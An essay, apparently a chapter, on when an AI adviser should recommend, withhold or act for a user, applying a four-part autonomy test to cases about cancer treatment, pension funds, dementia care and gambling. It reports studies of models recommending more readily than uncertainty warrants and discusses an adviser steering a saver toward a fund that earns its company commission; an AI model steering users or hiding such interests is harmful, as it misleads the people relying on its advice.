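A recommendation with reasons leaves the user the final decision and gives her an argument to examine. But *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that written reasoning made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. When people saw only the AI's verdict and it was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online participants without a tutoring background were wrong 76% of the time.

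The nurse needs reasons to assess a recommendation, but a well-worded explanation can also persuade her to accept a bad one. The adviser could keep its argument short and show her the clause in the rota and the figures for rent so that she can check them. It could also give the best reason against its recommendation.

Advice can also displace what the user already knows. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports that radiologists made less use of patients' clinical histories when they had an AI's prediction. Some reduction makes sense, since a good prediction leaves less for the history to add, but the actual reduction was about 2.6 times what that would justify. They remained active, but paid less attention to the history and kept their assessments closer to the AI's.

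The nurse's equivalent of a clinical history is what she hasn't told the adviser, such as how her father sounded on the phone last week. If the adviser recommends the clinic at once, she may never mention these things. Asking her first what it should know would take a minute and could also improve the recommendation.

People can also rely on advice too little. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* found that chess players ignored too much of the high-quality advice they received, and that weaker players lost more by sticking to their first idea. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered medical questions with and without seeing a model's answer and its sources. When the doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor switched to the correct answer 64% of the time. The model's help raised accuracy overall, but it also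 led doctors to rely on the model when they shouldn't have. An adviser that withholds every recommendation to prevent false reliance also loses the chance to correct people's mistakes.

When an adviser decides subject to veto, the user can only stop the decision. The adviser might write to the nurse, "I'll accept the clinic's offer on Friday unless you tell me not to." This saves her effort, but it treats her silence as agreement. If she is working nights and doesn't open the message, the adviser will accept the offer without her having any real say. Koralus describes a similar problem with pension schemes that enrol people by default, since some stay in only because they never look at the paperwork.

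*When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) explains that under European data protection law, a decision can count as solely automated even when a person takes part in it, if that person can't influence the outcome. A veto is useful only if the user knows about it, understands what will happen and has time to use it.

She must also have authorised the arrangement. She may want only a veto over a shift swap. If she is accepting a job, the adviser could draft the letter and wait for her to send it. That takes her one more tap, but it prevents her from accepting the job just by failing to respond.

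### Why informing also steers people

If questions can shift moral judgements and a useless option can change what people buy, withholding a recommendation still influences the user. Koralus quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the idea of nudging, as saying that "both choice architecture and nudges are inevitable", because people always choose within some arrangement of options. If so, an adviser can't avoid steering the nurse and can only choose where to steer her.

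Koralus disputes this. He points out that framing effects are hard to find and that many choices can be worded in several ways without changing the average result. Some effects also weaken with experience. For example, people tend to value things more because they own them, but experienced traders do so less. He also argues that a choice can have a frame that nobody designed, just as many old cities have a layout that no planner drew up. Sunstein counts even a romantic moon as choice architecture, and Koralus doubts that using the term so broadly is useful.

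Koralus is right that an unplanned influence differs from a nudge. But this distinction is a weaker defence of an AI adviser's influence than of the moon's, because a company has trained the adviser and it composes each answer for a particular person. His point about wording is more useful, because developers can test whether the order of two jobs changes what people choose, and use an arrangement that makes little difference. The choice of facts is harder to neutralise, because a fact the adviser leaves out can't affect the nurse's decision. No comparison can include everything, so the adviser has to judge what is relevant. It can reduce its influence by asking the nurse for her criteria first and telling her what it hasn't looked into.

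Koralus wants AI systems to work more like Socrates, asking questions that open up an inquiry instead of nudging people towards an end someone else has chosen. But a question can also be a nudge. "Have you thought about how your mother would cope?" favours the clinic, and the nurse may find it harder to resist than a plain recommendation because there is no stated view to disagree with. One check is whether the adviser would ask a matching question if the nurse were leaning towards the clinic, such as whether she might come to resent a job she took for her parents' sake.

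He also worries about personalised nudges, since people who each see something different can't easily notice or discuss what is influencing them. Suppose the nurse and her brother each ask the same adviser about their parents' care, and it begins with her career when answering her and his exhaustion when answering him. Each answer might be fair, but the siblings could end up arguing from different facts. They could discover this by showing each other their conversations.

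Dworkin's account doesn't require the adviser to be neutral, because procedural independence excludes only influences that subvert reflection. But withholding a recommendation doesn't guarantee that the adviser respects the user's autonomy. If the adviser thinks the clinic is better and arranges the facts to favour it, the nurse gets a recommendation that she can't recognise and may not have wanted. If she has said she wants the adviser's opinion, the adviser would do better to state it openly. If she hasn't, it should make the comparison as even as it can and offer its opinion separately.

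### Withholding because the adviser may be wrong

In machine learning, the usual reason for withholding an answer is that the system is unreliable. Researchers call this abstention, or deferral when the system passes the question to a person. The simplest rule does not depend on whether anyone wants the answer. It assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and a smaller penalty *d* to an abstention, so the system should abstain when its chance of being wrong is greater than *d*. If *d* is 0.2, the system answers only when it is at least 80% confident.

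Bhatt and Sargeant use "algorithmic resignation" for a broader practice in which an organisation deliberately limits AI help in certain situations. The system might withhold help when it is very uncertain or when a case is unlike anything in its training. An organisation could also bar access for some tasks, or give junior doctors more help than senior ones. It could shut off the system's output or only add a warning. In each case the organisation decides, often to protect itself from errors and legal trouble, so its reasons may have little to do with the user's autonomy.

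Either ground for withholding can apply without the other. If the adviser knows nothing about the hospital's management, it has a reason not to recommend the job even if the nurse presses it for an opinion. If it knows both employers well but she has asked only for facts, it should withhold even a recommendation that would probably be right. The first reason lasts until the adviser gets better information, and the second until the nurse decides she wants a recommendation.

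Unreliability can also be a reason to withhold facts, though autonomy rarely is. An adviser that is unsure of the hospital's rota shouldn't present it as certain in a comparison. It could tell her what it has and how sure it is, unless the information is so doubtful that it would only mislead her.

The adviser should tell the user why it is withholding a recommendation. If it says "I don't know enough about these employers to say", she can supply more information. If it says "You asked me for facts only, so I haven't given an opinion", she can change the setting. A vague reply such as "only you can decide this" could mean either, and might make the adviser's ignorance look like respect. Whether lack of knowledge is a good enough reason also depends partly on the user, because it depends on how bad a wrong recommendation would be for her compared with none. Someone who can easily change jobs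 again may prefer an uncertain recommendation to none.

An adviser may also have reason to hold back because the person does not need advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a system that gave advice only when it was likely to improve the decision. In a large experiment, people decided better with this system than when advice followed a fixed rule, and the system also helped them learn. An adviser could do the same for someone who has asked for recommendations, offering them where she tends to go wrong but not on matters she handles well. It should tell her that it does this, or she may take its silence for agreement.

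### What developers tell their models

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

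This rule addresses the test's first question, whether the user has endorsed being advised in this way, but on the hypothetical reading. The example also bears on the second question, because a user's wish to learn limits what her request for code covers. The clause about the user's interest allows the model to use its own view of what is good for her, though Anthropic also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

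Anthropic gives Claude a warning sign that bears on the third question, procedural independence. Claude may be manipulating someone if it is influencing her in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset her if she found out. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that it could have an outsized effect on society. The four questions don't cover that reason, since they all concern one user. It matters most on subjects such as abortion, where the same opinion could reach millions of people, and much less for the nurse's choice, where a good recommendation depends on her rent and parents.

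The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec concentrate more on the third question. They say that a model must not steer users to pursue its own agenda, whether by manipulating them, concealing relevant facts or emphasising viewpoints selectively. OpenAI also lists refusing to engage with controversial topics as a possible form of steering, and so accepts that silence isn't always neutral. The rule is narrower than Dworkin's condition because it doesn't cover flattery by an adviser with no agenda, which OpenAI addresses in a separate rule against sycophancy.

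OpenAI allows a model to push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but wants it to respect her final decision. For models that act on a user's behalf, OpenAI calls for an agreed scope covering what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and check. On the second question, then, OpenAI relies on what the user has actually agreed to. An adviser with access to the nurse's email should do the same.

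Both companies touch on the fourth question, whether the user can still review and withdraw her endorsement, mainly through their concern about dependence. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to support someone who relies on it emotionally while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support, which would make it easier for her to stop relying on Claude. But neither company's rules call for the model to regularly show a user how she has been relying on it and ask whether she wants to continue.

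## Applying the test to four cases

The test's four questions, about endorsement, coverage, procedural independence and withdrawal, have to determine what a model should tell a particular person, because neither company's rules do.

### Surgery or radiotherapy

A woman with cancer of the larynx asks an adviser which treatment she should have. Suppose surgery gives her an 80% chance of surviving five years but takes away her normal speech, while radiotherapy gives her a 60% chance and preserves her speech. These figures are invented, and the example ignores every other difference between the treatments.

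To compare surgery with radiotherapy, she needs to know how good life without normal speech would be for her. We can call this value *w*, on a scale where death is 0 and life with normal speech is 1. Someone whose *w* is 0.9 would find ten years without normal speech as good as nine with it. Surgery then scores 0.8*w* and radiotherapy 0.6, so the two are equal when *w* = 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

| Value of life without normal speech (w) | Surgery (0.8w) | Radiotherapy | Better option |
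|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.60 | Surgery |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.60 | Radiotherapy |

The medical facts are the same in every row. If the adviser assumes a w of 0.9 and recommends surgery, it decides how much the patient's voice matters to her, which isn't a medical question. Ranking the treatments by survival alone also decides this, but less visibly, because it sets w at 1 without mentioning speech. The patient requested a recommendation when she asked which treatment to have, so the answer to the first question is yes. The second question is the obstacle, because the choice depends on a value that she has neither told the adviser nor asked it to supply.

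Few people know their w. The adviser could estimate it by asking the patient how high her chance of survival with surgery would have to be before she preferred it to radiotherapy, which offers 60%. If she would switch at about 67%, her w is 0.9. If she would choose surgery only if it were certain to save her, her w is 0.6.

Her answers will probably give a range for w. If the range is 0.8 to 0.95, surgery is better throughout, and the adviser can recommend it. If it is 0.6 to 0.9, the better treatment depends on where in that range her w falls. While the plausible range includes 0.75, the adviser should withhold its recommendation or ask her more, unless she has endorsed a way of settling the matter.

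The threshold depends on the medical estimates. If surgery's chance fell to 65%, the threshold would rise to about 0.92, and a range of 0.6 to 0.9 would support radiotherapy. If the adviser knew only that surgery's chance was between 75% and 85%, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.80, and the patient's range would have to lie entirely above or below that interval to support a recommendation. A narrow range around the threshold is less of a problem. If her w is between 0.73 and 0.77, the worse treatment scores at most 0.016 below the better one, so the adviser can tell her that either choice fits what she has said.

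She might settle the matter by asking the adviser to put survival first, or to use the value that former patients give to life after surgery. On Dworkin's account she could also leave the weighing to the adviser, provided she understands that it will use its own w and has some idea what that is. *How do patients make decisions in the context of a multidisciplinary team*, a study of four cancer centres in the north of England, accepts that patients may justifiably delegate such decisions, but adds that the medical team must check that they aren't doing so because they feel powerless or lack information.

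### The debate over value-flexible AI

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised this problem in *Computer knows best?* (2019), using the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology. Watson gave doctors a colour-coded list of cancer treatments, with recommended ones in green, and ranked them by how long patients survived free of disease. The patient's values were considered only when she and her doctor discussed the list. McDougall thought this was too late, because respect for autonomy requires the patient's values to drive the ranking. She called for "value-flexible" AI that can rank treatments by each patient's goals. In the example, such a system would let the patient set w.

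In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused advice with decision-making, because Watson supplies evidence and the doctor and patient still decide. He also thought machine learning was well suited to accounting for differences between patients, and that doctors, too, present ranked options. But he worried that including a patient's values might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. McDougall (2019) answered in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that she saw opportunities in these systems as well as risks.

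Di Nucci is right that a patient can read a ranked list and choose the second item. But while the survival figures are evidence, putting surgery first adds a judgement about what matters, so a ranking by survival isn't purely medical either. His worry about opacity is a good reason not to fold w into a single score. The adviser could give the survival figures, then the threshold, and then the treatment that follows from the patient's own w.

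*Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) raises a related objection, that built-in values needn't interfere with a patient's autonomy if the system only assists in the decision. This is more reassuring about Watson, whose output a doctor interprets for the patient, than about an adviser the patient consults alone at home.

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest estimating a system's effect on autonomy by value-congruence, which is how well people's choices match what they say matters to them. Researchers use this measure for patient decision aids. According to the review *Clarifying Values*, decisions matched patients' values more often with multicriteria decision analysis, which scores options against several goals, than with other ways of clarifying values. The calculation with w is a very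 simple version of that method. But a good match doesn't show that the patient endorsed the process.

A recommendation can also fit a patient's stated goal but not her reason for having it. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Alice prefers a longer life to a comfortable one because she wants to see her granddaughter, who is not yet born. If chemotherapy is unlikely to keep her alive until the birth, she may no longer have reason to choose it. So an adviser should ask the patient why she weighs longer life against comfort as she does.

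### What patients would trade for their voices

For *Speech and survival*, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 12 firefighters and 25 business managers about a similar choice. Surgery offered about a 60% chance of surviving three years, while radiation offered a 30% to 40% chance but left speech normal or nearly normal. About a fifth would have chosen radiation to keep their voices. A letter in Wise, Fried and colleagues' *Speech and Survival* objected that none of these people had the disease.

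Later studies suggest that one value of w may be too simple even for one person. In *Quality compared to quantity of life in laryngeal cancer*, Hamilton, Bins and colleagues (2016) asked 114 people to value different outcomes. The best result of chemotherapy with radiotherapy scored 0.64 on average, the best result of surgery 0.56, and a poor result of surgery 0.33. Dividing the surgical scores by 0.64 gives a w of about 0.88 if surgery goes well and 0.52 if it goes badly. These values are on opposite sides of the threshold. A poor result of chemotherapy with radiotherapy scored only 0.32, so it can also be wrong to assume that this treatment spares the patient's quality of life.

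People may also focus on losing their voice and overlook the risk to swallowing. In *Treatment Priorities in Patients With a History of Laryngeal Cancer*, Upton, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked 151 treated patients to choose between hypothetical outcomes. Swallowing accounted for 25.7% of the weight in their choices, lifespan for 21.5% and voice for 9.2%. In the group's earlier study of healthy people, voice came second, after lifespan. Upton and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly, and the 2026 study leaves out patients who died. But they suggest that people expect throat cancer treatment to change their voice and may not expect it to affect how they eat. An adviser should therefore mention swallowing before it asks about w.

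Patients' average preferences can't supply the missing value. *Could Primary Chemoradiotherapy in T2 Glottic Cancers Yield Results Comparable to Primary* describes a review of 20 studies in which patients put cure and survival first and wouldn't give up large differences in survival for better function. Many such patients would choose surgery in the example. Yet *Post-Neoadjuvant Surveillance and Surgery as Needed Compared with Post-Neoadjuvant Surgery on Principle* reports that patients with oesophageal cancer would trade a 16% chance of five-year survival to avoid an operation. Professionals' guesses may be no better. In *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, 20% of patients would have accepted a shorter life to keep their voice or quality of life, but 46% of health care providers thought their patients would.

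### The values models bring

AI models seem readier to recommend than this uncertainty warrants. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models and 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. But when given each dilemma ten times, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the dilemmas. Even when they weren't told to choose, models recommended one of the options about 99% of the time.

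Each dilemma already included the patient's wishes and left little room for delay, so the models had less reason to ask than an adviser would have with our patient. Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model's choices gave to autonomy relative to other medical values. For four models, including GPT-5.2, the figure was 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These estimates depend partly on how reviewers labelled the values in each dilemma, and newer models may differ.

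Telling a model what a person values may not change its advice much. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) added statements such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life" to two medical cases. Four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment was. This was a small pilot in which the models scored themselves. Also, not every preference should change a treatment.

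Still, the phrase "given how much you value your voice" is poor evidence that the patient's w affected the answer. The adviser could show that it did by telling her the w at which its recommendation would change. Another AI adviser might also give her a different answer. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* found that ChatGPT tended to recommend treating brain aneurysms that specialists would have monitored, however the researchers worded the cases, while Claude didn't consistently favour either option.

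Procedural and substantive accounts can disagree about whether a patient's w is autonomous. Suppose she gives 0.98 because she has come to think that hardly anyone needs to hear from her. Dworkin's account lets the adviser use that figure if nothing subverted her reflection. Stoljar would trace it to a false belief about her worth, and Benson would doubt that she has the self-worth that autonomy requires. The adviser can ask whom she would miss talking to, and whether that changes her answer. If it doesn't, recommending surgery fits her values. A critic who thinks her answer isn't autonomous still has no better w to use instead.

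### A saver whose adviser starts earning commission

In January, a saver authorises an AI adviser to choose funds for the £50,000 he has put aside for retirement. He pays a flat subscription, has checked the adviser's record and can cancel at any time. The adviser picks a fund that charges 0.15% a year. The answer to each of the test's four questions is yes, so the adviser may decide for him. In September, the company behind the adviser starts to receive commission on a similar fund that charges 0.6%.

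His authorisation doesn't cover decisions that the commission could influence, because he endorsed an adviser that chose funds for his benefit alone. The adviser should tell him about the deal and ask whether he still wants it to decide. Until he answers, it can leave his savings in the fund it picked in January and keep paying his contributions into it, as he authorised under the old arrangement. If it stopped investing his contributions, they would build up in cash, which he didn't choose either.

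He probably wouldn't notice a switch to the more expensive fund, because the extra charge would cost him about £225 in the first year and ordinary market movements would hide that. Over 20 years, if the funds grew by 5% a year before charges, he would end up with about £10,600 less. His right to cancel gives him little protection until he knows there is something to review. The company should name the fund, the commission and the difference in charges, because a vague disclosure made no detectable difference in the Bayreuth experiment.

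The verdict would change if he understood the deal and accepted it, perhaps because the company waived his subscription fee in return. It might also change if the part of the system that picks funds had no information about commissions and outside auditors confirmed that payments didn't affect its choices. The process would then be much the same as the one he endorsed, though he should still hear about the deal.

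His acceptance wouldn't remove the company's other duties. *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice* explains that the law imposes duties of loyalty and care on professionals because their clients know less than they do and have to trust them. It argues that professional advice from AI should carry the same duties. It also argues that the threat of discipline, which can keep a human professional to the standard, probably wouldn't change how an AI system behaves. In the saver's case, regulators would do better to hold responsible the people who signed the commission deal.

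Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) similarly argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that a patient's consent can't make up for an AI tool that falls short of proper standards. By the same reasoning, the saver's informed consent makes the delegation his own, but it doesn't excuse the company for moving him into a fund that differs only in price.

Procedural and substantive theorists should agree that a hidden commission undermines the client's autonomy, since it interferes with his reflection and with his control over his money. They may disagree if he knows about the commission and accepts it. On Dworkin's account, he can autonomously leave decisions about his pension to the adviser for the next 20 years. Oshana would ask how much power he keeps over something so important. If these savings are his only security and he would lose a large part of them by leaving the fund, she would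 probably deny that he controls this part of his life, however content he is. The test's fourth question covers the cost of leaving, but gives no extra weight to how important the money is to him.

### A daughter who wants to be told

A woman looks after her mother, who has dementia, wanders at night and has left the gas on twice this month. The daughter sleeps about four hours before work. She has visited two care homes, and she asks the adviser, "Should I move her? Don't give me a list. Just tell me."

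The adviser should give a recommendation and its reasons, because she has clearly asked for a recommendation. Her exhaustion is a reason for care, but it doesn't by itself subvert her reflection, since tired people can still know that they need help with a decision.

The scope of her request is less clear, because "just tell me" could mean "apply my values" or "use yours". As in the treatment case, the adviser can look for the value that the answer depends on. If nobody can be with her mother at night, the answer may be the same however much weight the daughter gives to her mother's wish to stay at home. If the family could afford a night carer, the answer might depend on that weight. The adviser could find out by asking one or two questions, such as whether anyone else could stay overnight and what her mother used to say about care homes.

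The adviser might then reply, "I'd book a four-week stay at the home nearer to you. She isn't safe at night, and you can't go on like this. That puts her safety ahead of her wish to be in her own house, and you may see it differently." This gives the daughter an answer and lets her reject the value judgement behind it. It also addresses much of the worry about moral deference, because she could explain the decision to her sister. Unlike selling her mother's house, a trial stay lets her change her mind.

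The four questions concern only the user, and the daughter can't endorse anything on her mother's behalf. An adviser that applied the test to the daughter alone could therefore respect her autonomy and still help her wrong her mother. If the mother can still understand the choice and make it, she should decide where she lives, and the adviser should make recommendations only about what the daughter herself might do, such as how many nights to offer. If the mother can no longer decide, what she valued before her illness should count, even if the daughter wants something else.

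Suppose the daughter says that her own sleep and job shouldn't count. If she believes this on reflection, then on Dworkin's account the adviser should work from that belief, and might recommend that she pay for night care and keep her mother at home. Benson might think she has lost her sense of her own worth, and Stoljar might blame a false idea of what women owe their families. The adviser can mention that she has left herself out and that she can't help her mother if she collapses, which she can weigh by her own values. But it shouldn't give weight to her sleep without telling her and then present the result as following from what she said.

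### A gambler who asked the adviser to refuse

In March, after losing £2,000 in a weekend, a man tells his adviser never to give him a betting tip, even if he insists. One Saturday in June, he has lost £300 by teatime and demands a tip for the evening match. He says that he has changed his mind and that it's his money.

The adviser should refuse that evening and remind him why. He has endorsed refusal and is now asking for the opposite, but the March instruction covers exactly this demand, as Odysseus's orders to his crew covered his later pleas. The man gave the instruction after thinking about what gambling was doing to him, whereas he is making the demand while trying to win back a loss. The case of the woman who asked her adviser not to comment on her marriage was different because she hadn't told it what to do if she changed her mind.

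He must still be able to cancel the instruction, or it would bind him forever. But he shouldn't be able to cancel it just by making the demand he wanted the adviser to refuse. A delay solves this. He and the adviser could have agreed in March that any cancellation would take effect after three days. If they didn't, the adviser can offer to talk about the instruction on Tuesday. The delay suits only a restraint he requested, since permission to act for him should end as soon as he withdraws it.

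Refusing the gambler a tip also restricts him very little. Unlike Odysseus, who couldn't leave the mast, he can still place a bet or ask someone else for a tip, so he still decides what to do with his money. If he had asked the adviser to block payments from his bank account, refusing to lift the block would restrict him much more. The adviser would need explicit authority to do that, and an agreed way for him to end the arrangement.

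The adviser could also explain that tips rarely help. At odds that pay £191 for a £100 stake on an evenly balanced match, the average return is £95.50. But it shouldn't give this as its only reason, because he might then look for a better tipster without remembering what he asked for in March.

If he comes back on Tuesday having looked at his losses and wants to make £5 bets with friends, the adviser should drop the instruction even if it thinks this unwise. It would also have less reason to refuse if the March instruction was never really his, for example because his brother-in-law dictated it and threatened to throw him out. Even while the instruction stands, he can ask how odds work to help his son with a maths problem.

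The theories differ more sharply on a gambler who never asked for restraint. Suppose he has thought calmly about his gambling and is glad of it, like Frankfurt's willing addict. Under Dworkin's 1981 formula, his demand for a tip is his own if nothing subverted that reflection, so refusing it wouldn't protect his autonomy. The 1988 definition would also require that he could change his desire to gamble. Knutzen would ask whether he can still see that losing the rent money is a reason to stop. If he can't, Knutzen would doubt that he is autonomous, however sincerely he approves of his gambling. An adviser might still refuse because his children need somewhere to live, but it should tell him that it is doing so for their sake.
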